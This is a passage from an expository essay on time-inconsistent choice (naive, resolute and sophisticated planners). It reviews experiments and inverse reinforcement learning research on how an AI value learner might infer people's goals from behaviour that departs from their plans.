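Hey and Lotito ran what they believed was the first experiment of this kind, reported in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2007; journal version 2009). They gave 50 students 12 decision trees, which are sequences of choices and chance events. In one tree, a student first chooses between down and up. Down gives a 25 per cent chance of £31 and otherwise £1. Up gives a 75 per cent chance of nothing and a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of £50.

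At the start, a plan to go up and gamble gives a 20 per cent chance of £50, and a plan to go up and take the £30 gives a 25 per cent chance of £30. Some people like the planned gamble best then, but would rather have the certain £30 once they are offered it.

A naive person with these preferences goes up, intending to gamble, but then takes the £30 if they get the chance. Going down would have paid them £1 more whatever happened. A sophisticated person foresees this and goes down. A resolute person goes up and gambles.

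People who follow expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, never reverse their preferences in such a tree. All three accounts predict the same behaviour for them, as they do for exponential discounters choosing over time.

Hey and Lotito inferred the students' plans from auction bids, because asking about the plans directly might have put the idea of planning into the students' heads. Students bid in groups of five for the right to play each tree, and the highest bidder on one randomly drawn tree paid the second-highest bid and kept the winnings. The best strategy in such an auction is to bid what the tree is worth to you. In the tree above, naive and resolute students should both bid the value of the planned gamble, while sophisticated students should bid only the value of going down. Hey and Lotito could therefore use the bids to infer which students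 expected to gamble, and compare those expectations with the students' later choices.

The naive account fitted 25 students best, the resolute account 20 and the sophisticated account 5. The distinction between the types matters most for the 28 students whose data clearly rejected expected utility. The naive account fitted 15 of them best, the resolute account 12 and the sophisticated account 1.

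These counts are very uncertain. As Hey and Lotito point out, people in such experiments give a different answer about 25 to 35 per cent of the time when they face the same question twice, and the study had only 24 observations per student. By their own formula, one student they count as naive has a 34 per cent chance of being naive and about a 33 per cent chance of being each of the other two types.

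Hey and Lotito were surprised that so many students were resolute, because they had expected this to be difficult. They suggest the procedure encouraged it. Students had 15 minutes to study each set of four trees and could practise as often as they liked, so they may have settled on a strategy and then carried it out. Most people do not rehearse a plan to go to the gym, and they have to carry it out days or weeks later.

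### Different tasks, different proportions

Hey and Panaccione's *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2009) used a simpler task. Participants divided €40 between two options, Left and Right, knowing the chance of each. A random draw picked one option, and they lost whatever they had put on the other. They then divided the remaining money between a new Left and Right, and another draw decided how much they could earn. Each participant did this 27 times with different probabilities. The published version, *Dynamic decision making. What do people do?* (2011), reports that most participants were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive.

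They also tested for a myopic type, who treats every decision as the last. A naive person does look ahead, though wrongly. In the gym example, the naive agent joins, while a myopic agent would consider only the fee and go home. The sophisticated agent also goes home, but the myopic agent would do so without predicting anything.

The difference matters for interpreting *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* (Caferra, Hey and colleagues, 2023), which used much the same task but did not tell participants the probabilities. Participants had to judge them by watching a box of squares that kept changing colour. Of 58 participants who could earn money, the study classed 57 per cent as expected-utility maximisers, 36 per cent as resolute, 5 per cent as myopic and 2 per cent as sophisticated. It did not include a naive type, so any naive participants must have been put in one of these groups, and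 the 5 per cent does not show that naive people are rare.

The 36 per cent may also reflect misclassification. Before the experiment, Caferra and colleagues simulated agents of each type to see whether their method could identify them. It recognised every myopic agent, but it classed 30 per cent of the sophisticated agents and 38 per cent of the expected-utility maximisers as resolute. It could therefore have classed about 36 per cent of people as resolute even if none were. Misclassification may not be the whole explanation, because a group of expected-utility maximisers should also have produced more people classed as sophisticated than the experiment found. The error rates may also differ in the analysis of the experimental data, which penalised models with more parameters.

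The estimates for individual participants raise another problem. In the model, δ measures how uncertain a person is about each probability. If δ is 0.05, they treat a true chance of 60 per cent as lying between 57 and 63 per cent. If δ is zero, the person maximises expected utility and their preferences never reverse. None of the 21 participants classed as resolute has an estimated δ above 0.05, and for ten of them it is 0.01. So even if these people did keep to a plan, they would have had very little desire to abandon it.

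With a δ of 0.01, the resolute model and the expected-utility model should also fit almost equally well. But for one of these ten participants, the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, is −104 under the resolute model and −156 under expected utility. Such a large gap suggests that the fitting went wrong.

In *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2016), Georgalos found that sophisticated people were much more common. He used a transparent machine that blew 20 balls of three colours around too fast for participants to count them. Participants divided tokens among the colours, learned that one colour had not come up, and could then redivide the tokens they had put on the other two. Of the 58 participants, 31 fitted expected utility, 14 were sophisticated, 7 were naive and 6 were resolute. Georgalos notes that this contradicts Hey and Panaccione's result, but thinks the tasks are too different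 to compare directly.

Georgalos's similarly titled later paper, *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2020), appears to reanalyse the same experiment with a different model of random error. This time 30 participants departed clearly from expected utility, of whom 18 were sophisticated, 9 naive and 3 resolute. That is half the number of resolute people found in the earlier analysis of the same choices.

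| Experiment | People | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito, all students | 50 | 25 | 20 | 5 | not separated |
| Hey and Lotito, expected utility clearly rejected | 28 | 15 | 12 | 1 | none |
| Hey and Panaccione | not given here | few | majority | significant minority | few myopic |
| Caferra and colleagues, paid | 58 | not tested | 21 | 1 | 33 expected utility, 3 myopic |
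| Caferra and colleagues, unpaid | 58 | not tested | 14 | 0 | 39 expected utility, 5 myopic |
| Georgalos, 2016 analysis | 58 | 7 | 6 | 14 | 31 expected utility |
| Georgalos, 2020 analysis | 58 | 9 | 3 | 18 | 28 expected utility |

Resolute people are anywhere from a small minority to the largest group, depending on the task and the analysis. These experiments are a reason for a learner to include the resolute type among the types it considers, but they don't establish how common it is.

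### From risk to delay

Results about risk may not carry over to delay. A person in Hey and Lotito's tree is tempted to abandon the plan because the £30 is certain, while a person at the gym door is tempted because the effort is immediate. Someone might resist one temptation and give in to the other, and the experiments on risk were not designed to test this.

Psychologists have collected much more evidence on plans that people have to carry out later, but they usually compare intentions with actions rather than fit models of choice. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) estimates that people act on their intentions about half the time. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pools 47 experiments that changed people's intentions. On average, intentions moved by 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour by only 0.36.

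The same person may keep one intention and drop another, so we can't conclude that half of people are resolute and half are not. A resolute person may drop a plan because they learned something new. A naive person keeps any plan that still looks best when the time comes, which must be true of many ordinary intentions. Sheeran and Webb report that people are more likely to act on intentions that stay stable over time, so many of the intentions people carry out may be ones they never wanted to abandon.

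New Year's resolutions should be a harder test, because people often resolve to do things they have failed to do before. Oscarsson, Carlbring and colleagues (2020), in *A large-scale experiment on New Year's resolutions*, followed 1,066 people for a year. At the end, 55 per cent of those who replied considered themselves successful.

That rate is higher than one might expect from the naive account, but it is probably an overestimate. People judged their own success, and those who had given up may have been less likely to reply. Volunteers for a study of resolutions may also take them more seriously than most people do.

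Of the participants who had resolved to start doing something, 59 per cent reported success, compared with 47 per cent of those who had resolved to avoid or stop something. One possible reason is that people may come to enjoy a new activity but must keep resisting something they have given up. But participants chose their own resolutions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Oscarsson and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive different amounts of support. People who received some support did better than both those who received very little and those who received the most. Whether someone keeps a resolution therefore depends partly on their circumstances, so a learner should be careful about treating resoluteness as a fixed trait.

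### When a kept plan shows resoluteness

Keeping to a plan shows resoluteness only if the person would rather have done something else at the time. If someone resolves to run every morning and still does in December, the record of their runs would be the same whether they struggled out of bed each day or found by February that they liked running.

The experiments on risk have the same problem, even though the experimenters controlled every payoff. Georgalos (2020) points out that a person who commits to a plan behaves exactly like one who takes in new information in a way that never changes their preferences. The second person, like Machina's gambler, needs no willpower, and would turn down the £30 in Hey and Lotito's tree because they prefer the gamble.

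Hey and Lotito never directly observe the temptation that a resolute student is supposed to resist. None of their trees offers the choice between £30 and an 80 per cent chance of £50 without an earlier risk of getting nothing. In their model, a resolute student makes every choice as part of a plan formed before that risk, so the student's choices don't reveal what they would prefer once the risk has passed. Hey and Lotito have to infer this preference from a formula fitted to the student's other choices and bids. If the formula is slightly wrong, a student they class as resolute may not have been tempted at all.

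A person can seem to keep to a plan without having made one. Hey and Panaccione note that some people may simply divide their money in proportion to the chances. If Left has a 60 per cent chance and then a 70 per cent chance, they put €24 of the €40 on Left, and later put €16.80 of that €24 on Left again. They are only applying the same rule twice, but they would have written down the same amounts if someone had asked them for a plan at the start.

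One way to detect resoluteness is to compare people who face the same choice with and without a plan. According to the principle of separability, which McClennen's resolute person rejects, having a plan should make no difference. Studies of if-then plans come close to this comparison because they assign the planning at random. All participants have the same kind of goal, but only some decide exactly when and how to act on it, for example "If it is six o'clock on Monday, then I will go to the gym".

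*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) pooled 642 tests of such plans. Planning improved results by an average of 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on what the studies measured. The plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

The effect of if-then plans is hard to explain with either the purely naive or the purely sophisticated model. Both agents choose by comparing rewards when they act, and an if-then plan adds no reward or penalty, so it should not change what they do. The effect does fit Holton's idea that people keep resolutions by not reconsidering them.

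But if-then plans may also work by reminding people, and a reminder can help someone who still wants to reach the goal. The larger effect among highly motivated people suggests that reminders are at least part of the explanation. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to use a task that nobody could forget and ask people in the comparison group what they wanted to do when the moment came. If most of them wanted to give up, and people with a plan carried on despite also wanting to give up, the plan would be holding them to something they no longer preferred.

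A value learner that observes one person over a long period could look for a similar pattern. Suppose someone nearly always exercises on days when they planned to, and almost never on other days. This is some evidence that plans affect what they do, but they may plan exercise only for days when they expect to have time and energy. The evidence would be stronger if something outside their control, such as a class timetable, had set the days, and if they often said on arriving that they would rather be at home.

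## What each model infers about a person's goals

The experiments don't show how common each type is, so a learner that assumes a single type will be wrong about some people. The harm depends on how much the inferred goals differ between types, which we can calculate exactly in the gym example.

### The gym example in reverse

Earlier sections set the benefit of exercising at 30 and predicted what the person would do. A learner instead observes what the person does and must infer the benefit, b. Suppose it knows that joining costs 1, that exercising costs 16 and that the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Suppose also that the person makes no random errors.

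At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + b/3 = b/3 − 9, which is positive if b is above 27. Once the person is a member, exercising is worth −16 + b/2, which is positive only if b is above 32.

A naive person joins if b is above 27, because they expect to exercise, but then exercises only if b is above 32. A resolute person joins if b is above 27 and then exercises. A sophisticated person predicts whether they would exercise as a member. If b is below 32, they would skip the exercise and lose the fee, so they don't join. If b is above 32, they would exercise, and the plan is worth at least 32/3 − 9, or about 1.7, so they join.

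| What the learner sees | If naive | If sophisticated | If resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves without joining | b below 27 | b below 32 | b below 27 |
| Joins, then skips | b between 27 and 32 | impossible | impossible |
| Joins and exercises | b above 32 | b above 32 | b above 27 |

The types behave alike if b is below 27 or above 32. Between those values, the same goal leads to three different behaviours. If b is 30, a sophisticated person leaves, and a learner that assumes they are naive or resolute concludes that b is below 27. The learner would see no reason to help them exercise, although they would give up as much as 1 for an arrangement that made them do it. A resolute person with the same b exercises, and a learner that assumes either of the other types concludes that b is above 32.

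If the person is naive, they join and skip, which no value of b can explain under the other two models, so a learner using either of those models at least has a sign that it is wrong. In this example, treating a naive person as sophisticated can lead to a loose bound on b or a contradiction, but never to a false bound. The reverse mistake can lead to a false bound without any sign of the error.

Most of the evidence favoured partial naivete, which is easy to add. Let k̂ be the discount parameter that the person expects to have once they are a member. They join only if b is above both 27 and 16(1 + k̂). With a k̂ of 0.8, the second threshold is 28.8, so if someone joins and then skips, their b is between 28.8 and 32. If k̂ is below about 0.69, the bounds are the same as for a completely naive person, so the learner doesn't need to know k̂ exactly.

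The true k matters much more. The full plan is worthwhile at the start if b is above (1 + 2k)(1 + 16/(1 + k)), and exercising is worthwhile for a member if b is above 16(1 + k). With a k of 2, these thresholds are about 32 and 48. A naive person who joins and skips might therefore have a b of 30 and a k of 1, or a b of 40 and a k of 2, so the learner has to infer b and k together.

### How random errors soften the bounds

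The Boltzmann models of Skalse and Abate allow for random errors. If α is 1, joining looks better than leaving by 1 to a naive person with a b of 30, so they join with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Once they are a member, going home is better than exercising by 1, so they skip with the same probability. The chance that they join and then skip is 0.53.

Here is the chance of joining and then skipping for other benefits and types, using the corrected formula for the resolute person:

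| Benefit b | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |

A learner that assumes naivete still finds a benefit near 30 most likely, but it can no longer rule out 20. If it assumes sophistication, 30 becomes less likely than either 20 or 33, because the person may have had little interest in exercising and joined by mistake (20), or wanted to exercise and skipped by mistake (33). A learner that assumes resoluteness favours a low benefit and the explanation that the person joined by mistake. Allowing for errors removes the contradiction that would have shown that the model was wrong, and leaves the learner with a plausible but false estimate.

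Leaving also becomes less informative in the sophisticated model. Joining is worth −1 whether b is 5 or 31, because the person expects to skip the exercise either way. They leave with probability 0.73 in both cases, so the learner cannot tell someone who doesn't care about fitness from someone who nearly cares enough to exercise. In the naive model, the probability of leaving falls from 0.73 when b is 20 to 0.27 when b is 30.

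Repeated observation helps distinguish naive people from sophisticated ones. If α is 1, joining and skipping ten years in a row is about eleven times as probable for a naive person with a b of 30 as for any sophisticated person.

### Inferring goals, discounting and type together

Evans and colleagues built a learner that does not have to fix k, α or the person's type in advance. It starts from a rule for how an agent values an action a in situation s, when it treats that situation as d steps away:

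EU(s, d, a) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, d + 1, a′)]

The first term is the utility of the action, discounted for the delay d. The second is the expected value of what follows, where s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The agent chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with EU in place of Q. When the agent actually acts, d is zero.

The rule is recursive because each simulated choice depends on a simulation of the choice after it. The types differ only in the delay they use to simulate a′, which is d + 1 for the naive agent and 0 for the sophisticated one.

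Unlike Skalse and Abate's sophisticated agent, this one foresees its random errors as well as its preference reversals. With a b of 30 and an α of 1, it expects to exercise by mistake 27 per cent of the time if it joins. Seen from the start, exercising after joining is worth 2, so joining is worth −1 + 0.27 × 2 = −0.46 instead of −1. This makes the agent somewhat more likely to join.

To infer a person's goals from their behaviour, the learner compares many possible people. Each is a combination of utilities, a k, an α, a type and a set of beliefs about the world, such as which shops are open. Evans and colleagues treat these features as independent, with every value inside a fixed range equally likely at first. The learner multiplies each combination's initial probability by the probability that such a person would take the observed actions, then rescales the results so that they add up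 to 1. The probability that the person prefers one restaurant to another is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations in which they do.

### Donut stores and a vegetarian cafe

Evans and colleagues tested the learner on a small street map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Each restaurant gives some utility on arrival and some a step later, so a nearby donut shop can be tempting even if the cafe is better overall.

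In one case, a person takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes the second donut store, and stops there for a donut. Someone who wanted a donut all along would have gone to the first store, which is closer to the start, and someone set on the cafe would have kept walking. The learner infers that the person either makes many random errors or is naive. If they are naive, they must value the cafe more than the donut, or they would not have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut when they pass the store. These two limits correspond to the 27 and 32 in the gym example.

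In another case, the person reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the second donut store. A sophisticated person would do this if they valued the cafe but knew they would give in to a donut on the shorter route. The learner infers that the cafe's utility falls within a range that depends on k. If the cafe were worth too little, the person would have gone directly for a donut, and if it were worth much more, they could have walked past the store without giving in. If the noodle shop is closed, another explanation is that the person was heading there and didn't know it was closed.

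In one case, the same person makes three trips, eating donuts on two and taking the long route to the cafe on the other. A learner that ignores time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the cafe trip as an error. Evans and colleagues' learner, which allows for time inconsistency, gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the person prefers the cafe. The long route is strong evidence for this because someone who preferred donuts would have little reason to take it. The probability is higher if the learner's prior gives less weight to frequent random errors.

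This is only a modest preference for the cafe. But the learner that counts choices would serve this person donuts, while an unsure learner could wait for more evidence or ask them.

### Comparing the learner with human judges

Evans and colleagues had no way to check the true preferences of an imaginary diner, so they compared the learner's conclusions with those of people who saw the same trips.

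In the first experiment, 120 people saw two trips that suggested a preference for the cafe, followed by one of the two single trips. They then rated four explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest when the person stopped for a donut, and avoiding temptation highest when the person took the long route. They gave lower ratings to a wish for variety and a liking for long walks.

In the second experiment, 71 people saw one of the trips without any background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as not knowing about the first donut store or liking the second one better. The learner also ranked time inconsistency below these explanations, because it fits the trips only if the utilities fall within a narrow range. The range is also narrow in the gym example, where a naive person who makes no errors joins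 and skips only 5 per cent of the time if b is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

Another 50 people saw the three trips and said which restaurant the person preferred. Evans and colleagues report that 54 per cent chose the cafe, close to the learner's 0.59. But that is 27 people, which could easily happen if they were all guessing. The result does suggest that people do not simply count choices, since the person chose donuts on two of the three trips.

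Agreement with human judges is also weak evidence that the inferred preferences are right. Fedyk found that people foresee much of others' present bias, which gives some reason to trust such judgements, but Evans and colleagues themselves call for other ways to evaluate these algorithms.

### The missing resolute type

This learner does not consider the possibility that a person is resolute. A resolute person with the same tastes would walk past the second donut store and eat at the cafe. The learner can explain this only by inferring that the person discounts little or not at all, or likes the cafe so much that being near the donuts would not change their choice.

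In the gym example, a resolute person with a b of 28 and a k of 1 joins and exercises. If the learner keeps k at 1, it must infer that b is above 32, but it can also infer that k is zero, in which case any b above 17 fits. It then mispredicts unplanned choices. If someone offers this person a free session at the gym door on a day when they have no plan, exercising is worth −16 + 28/2 = −2 to them, and they decline. The learner that takes them for a patient person values the session at −16 + 28 = 12 and predicts that they will accept.

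### What a wrong model costs

The most common mistake is to assume that people have no systematic bias. In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who has nine days to write a paper, cares about it, and starts on the last possible day. The work takes the same effort on any day and finishing earlier is slightly better, so a person without bias would do it on the first day or never.

One learner assumes the person is optimal apart from random errors. After the person waits six days, it is very confident that they don't care about the paper. An assistant that acted on this might clear the paper from their calendar three days before they meant to write it. When the person finishes the paper after all, the learner attributes the whole sequence to random error, and its estimate of how much they care returns close to its starting value. A second learner, which allows for hyperbolic discounting,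 never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

The second learner avoids the mistake by allowing that discounting might explain the delay, but other explanations would also work. Heidhues and Strack's result implies that a person without present bias may wait if the effort a task takes varies from day to day. A learner that allowed for this would also have been slower to conclude that the person doesn't care about the task.

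Designers also cannot rely on poor predictions to reveal a bad model. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A learner that models this person as enjoying boring work predicts their actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A learner that models the goal correctly but gets a few details wrong may do worse. Testing predictions of finer details, such as how the person works, may not favour the right explanation either. Steinhardt and Evans point out that language models that did not use grammatical structure had predicted the next word better than models built around it.

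They also note that companies often have brief records of many people rather than long records of each. This matters especially for time inconsistency, because a learner that sees some people sign up at the front desk and others skip the gym cannot tell whether anyone did both.

Assuming the wrong bias can also be harmful. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

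Shah and colleagues tried to avoid assuming a particular bias by training a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan, including naive and sophisticated discounters. This sometimes produced better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the gain, even when the learner already knew the rewards for some tasks. They concluded that learners still need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

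### How accurate the model needs to be

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with several biases, including hyperbolic discounting, and so knew the true rewards. A learner that treated these people as merely error-prone often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess about the rewards.

In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still inferred goals better than one that assumed only random errors. The same was true when the learner assumed steep exponential discounting but the person looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. However, Chan and colleagues' formula for hyperbolic discounting does not distinguish naive from sophisticated people, so their results do not show what happens when a learner mistakes one for the other.

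They also found that a bias can make people's goals easier to infer if the learner models it correctly. In a driving simulation, they gave each driver one of four sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so the learner found out almost nothing about what they wanted. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and observing them removed about half of the learner's uncertainty. The gym example is similar. An exponential discounter with a known γ reveals only whether b is above or below one threshold, while a naive person who joins and then skips reveals both an upper and a lower limit on b.

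Peysakhovich's *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019) comes closer to testing a confusion between types. It models a person as two systems, a fast one that prefers a donut and a slow one that prefers a kale smoothie. The slow system chooses, but overruling the fast one takes mental effort. If the effort required is moderate, the person eats a donut today but would commit to kale for tomorrow.

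A learner that assumed rationality inferred that the simulated person liked donuts, because the person ate a donut whenever they started near one. Learners with the right two-system model inferred the true preferences. A learner that assumed sophistication still ranked the naive person's preferences correctly, but one that assumed naivete got the sophisticated person's preferences wrong.

This matches the pattern in the error-free gym example, but the labels have different meanings. Here, a naive person's fast system does not anticipate being overruled, which is different from failing to foresee one's own reversals. The result is a reason to test both directions of the mistake in the standard model, but it is not enough to justify making sophistication the default.

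Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors in the model of a person can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. When actions vary continuously, for any set of observations there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but whose rewards the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner observed, so Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice.

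Their more encouraging theorem limits the expected squared error to 2/c times the average gap between the assumed behaviour and the real behaviour. It applies if the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the rewards, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount set by c. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as a reward grows, it must not become more likely again as that reward grows further.

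The gym example, though simple, does not meet this condition, so the guarantee does not cover it. In the sophisticated Boltzmann model, the chance of joining stays at 0.27 for every b below 32 and then jumps to 0.84. When Hong and colleagues apply the theorem to short-sightedness, they consider a person whose exponential discount factor differs from the one the learner assumes, and such a person never has a preference reversal.

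Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. They recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a model to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The learner's estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved as the researchers moved its assumptions from near-perfect play towards the model of real play. The players' errors came from misjudging physics, so the experiments do not show how much harm a learner's mistake about people's foresight would do.

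### Recent work on people who plan imperfectly

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly focused on limits on attention, memory and planning depth, but it is still relevant to whether a learner can compensate for a wrong planning model by adjusting the rewards.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice on the road. They gave a standard IRL algorithm the driver's true rewards and let it adjust a bonus for driving on ice, the discount rate and the amount of random error. It still could not reproduce the driver's behavior. The simulated driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the imitation mostly avoided one of them and sometimes failed to reach its destination. A learner with the right model of attention could recover how strongly simulated drivers tended to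 overlook ice and traffic cones, though it was less accurate about parked cars. This learner already knew the drivers' rewards, which a value learner does not.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More than Irrational*, likewise recovered the memory limits of simulated people from fewer than 100 steps of navigation.

The results with real people are less clear. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), Kim, Jeong and colleagues studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their algorithm assumes that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number changes with the situation. It correctly predicted 65 per cent of actions in the road-crossing task and 72 per cent in the overtaking task, compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard algorithm.

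The two algorithms inferred similar rewards. The correlation between them was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, not far from the correlation between repeated runs of the same algorithm. A better planning model may therefore improve predictions without changing the inferred goals much. But nobody knows these people's true rewards, so both algorithms could be wrong in the same way. A method that copied actions without inferring rewards predicted better than either, at 69 and 79 per cent. The tasks also involved looking a few seconds ahead, so they are little help in understanding people who abandon plans over weeks.

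All of these learners treat a person's way of planning as a fixed trait or a fixed response to the situation, but people can also improve with practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a demonstrator whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero over time. They prove that an observer can work out which action is best for such a person, but that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the full reward function. Their simplest method is to take the person's most recent action as the best one.

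Suppose a gym member with a b of 30 is naive in the first year and joins without exercising, then becomes sophisticated and never joins again. A learner that assumes the member stays naive needs a b between 27 and 32 to explain the first year and a b below 27 to explain the rest, so it has to treat some of the behaviour as error. A learner that allows the type to change can explain every year with a b of 30. Copying the latest action would imply that staying at home is best for this person, although each January they would still rather join and exercise if they could trust themselves to go.

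## What behaviour alone cannot reveal, and what other data add

In the last section's gym example, the learner knew how large the drawbacks of joining and exercising were and had to infer only the benefit. A real learner rarely knows this, so it can be unable to distinguish people who have very different goals but behave identically. Researchers call this problem partial identifiability, and it can remain even if the learner has the right behavioural model and unlimited data.

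### Different goals behind the same behaviour

With a k of 1 and rewards of −1 for joining, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits, the naive person in the Boltzmann model with an α of 1 joins 73 per cent of the time. Once they are a member, they skip the exercise 73 per cent of the time.

A second naive person enjoys joining (a reward of 1), slightly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no later benefit from it (0). Joining is again worth 1, because this person plans to join and then go home, and exercising as a member is again worth −1. They behave exactly like the first person, although only the first wants to be fit.

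Sophisticated people can be just as hard to tell apart. A sophisticated person with the original rewards leaves without joining 73 per cent of the time, and so does one who dislikes joining (−1), dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it. Both expect to go home if they join, so the benefits of exercise don't affect their choice.

Skalse and Abate work out how large this ambiguity is. In the Boltzmann model, the chance of each action depends only on the differences between the Q-values in that situation. Subtracting the same number from all of them changes nothing. Two reward functions differ by "naive potential shaping" if, for some function Φ that assigns a number to each situation,

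Q₂ᴺ(s, a) = Q₁ᴺ(s, a) − Φ(s)

for every situation s and action a. Sophisticated potential shaping has the same definition, but with the Q-values of the canonical sophisticated policy. Skalse and Abate prove that, in any task certain to end within a fixed number of steps, Boltzmann-naive behaviour determines the reward function up to naive potential shaping and no further. The same holds for Boltzmann-sophisticated behaviour and sophisticated potential shaping. Every choice of Φ gives a reward function that fits, and one can find it by working backwards from the end of the task.

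The gym task has five rewards, counting the two ways of going home, but only two choices. For each choice, behaviour reveals only how strongly the person leans towards one action, so three degrees of freedom remain in the rewards. The two naive people above differ by a Φ of 30 in the situation where someone has exercised and is about to enjoy the benefits. Skalse and Abate have no equally exact result for resolute people, whose actions can depend on how much time has passed.

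### Using the rewards with a different discount function

The behaviour of exponential discounters also leaves their reward function ambiguous, but this usually does little harm. Reward functions that differ by ordinary potential shaping have the same optimal policy, so a learner can act on any of them as long as it keeps the person's discount factor γ.

The ambiguity matters when the learner discounts differently from the person, for example to give the future more weight than they do at the gym door. Under exponential discounting with a γ of 0.9, the best course for the first naive person is to join and exercise, while for the second it is to join and go home. The learner cannot infer from their behaviour which of these to help with.

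Skalse and Abate prove two general results about this. Suppose the person discounts by a function d₁ and follows any of the three Boltzmann models, and the learner is trying to predict what any of the three would do with the same rewards under a function d₂.

The first result (Theorem 8) applies when d₁(t) and d₂(t) differ at some delay t up to |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of situations. In that case, there is at least one task of limited length in which, for every reward function, another reward function produces the same behaviour under d₁ but different behaviour under d₂.

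The second result (Theorem 9) covers nearly all tasks of limited length but fewer pairs of discount functions. It applies when the two functions give the next step different weights relative to the current one (d₁(1)/d₁(0) ≠ d₂(1)/d₂(0)). The task only has to contain one situation, other than the end, that the person can make more or less likely through their choice of action. In every such task, each reward function again has a rival of this kind.

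Both results extend to finding the optimal policy of an exponential discounter, with one exception each. The first doesn't apply when d₁ is also exponential over those delays, and the second doesn't apply when d₁(1)/d₁(0) equals the exponential discounter's γ. For example, a hyperbolic discounter with a k of 1 and an exponential discounter with a γ of 1/2 both weight the next step by 1/2, so the second result doesn't apply. But they weight the step after that by 1/3 and 1/4 respectively, so the first result does.

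Neither result covers confusion between types that share a discount function, because d₁ and d₂ are then equal. The gym example shows that this problem can still arise. If the two naive people became sophisticated and k stayed at 1, the first would usually leave and the second would usually join. The results also assume that the learner knows how the person discounts, and Skalse and Abate leave wrong assumptions about discounting to future work.

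They also allow any reward function, so outside knowledge can reduce the ambiguity. If the learner knows how error-prone this naive person is, and that the rewards for joining, exercising and going home are −1, −16 and 0, then the two numbers revealed by behaviour determine both b and k.

Watching people in several environments may help too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that sufficiently different environments let a learner apply its conclusions to new ones, even if it never fully identifies the reward. But Skalse and Abate note that earlier work on combining environments assumes exponential discounting. Armstrong and Mindermann note that more environments help when the person acts optimally, but may not when the learner doesn't know how irrational the person is.

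### Savers who look the same

Pollak showed that naive and sophisticated people with the same goals behave identically if their utility is logarithmic. Suppose someone has 120 to spend over three periods, with a β of 1/2 and a δ of 1. A naive person spends 60 and plans to spend 30 in each later period. In the second period, they instead spend 40 and leave 20 for the third. A sophisticated person foresees this change but still spends 60 at the start.

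The two agree because utility is logarithmic. The second self will spend two thirds of whatever the first self saves. This split changes the first self's valuation by a fixed amount regardless of the sum saved, so foreseeing it gives the first self no reason to save more or less. A resolute person would spend 60, 30 and 30, so the spending record does distinguish that person from the other two.

Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, extend the result to utility functions of the form c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where c is consumption. A higher θ means the person is less willing to let consumption vary over time, and logarithmic utility is the case θ = 1. For any discount function that makes the person time-inconsistent, the sophisticated type saves a larger share of wealth than the naive type when θ is above 1 and a smaller share when it is below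 1. The only exceptions are the last two periods, when both save the same share.

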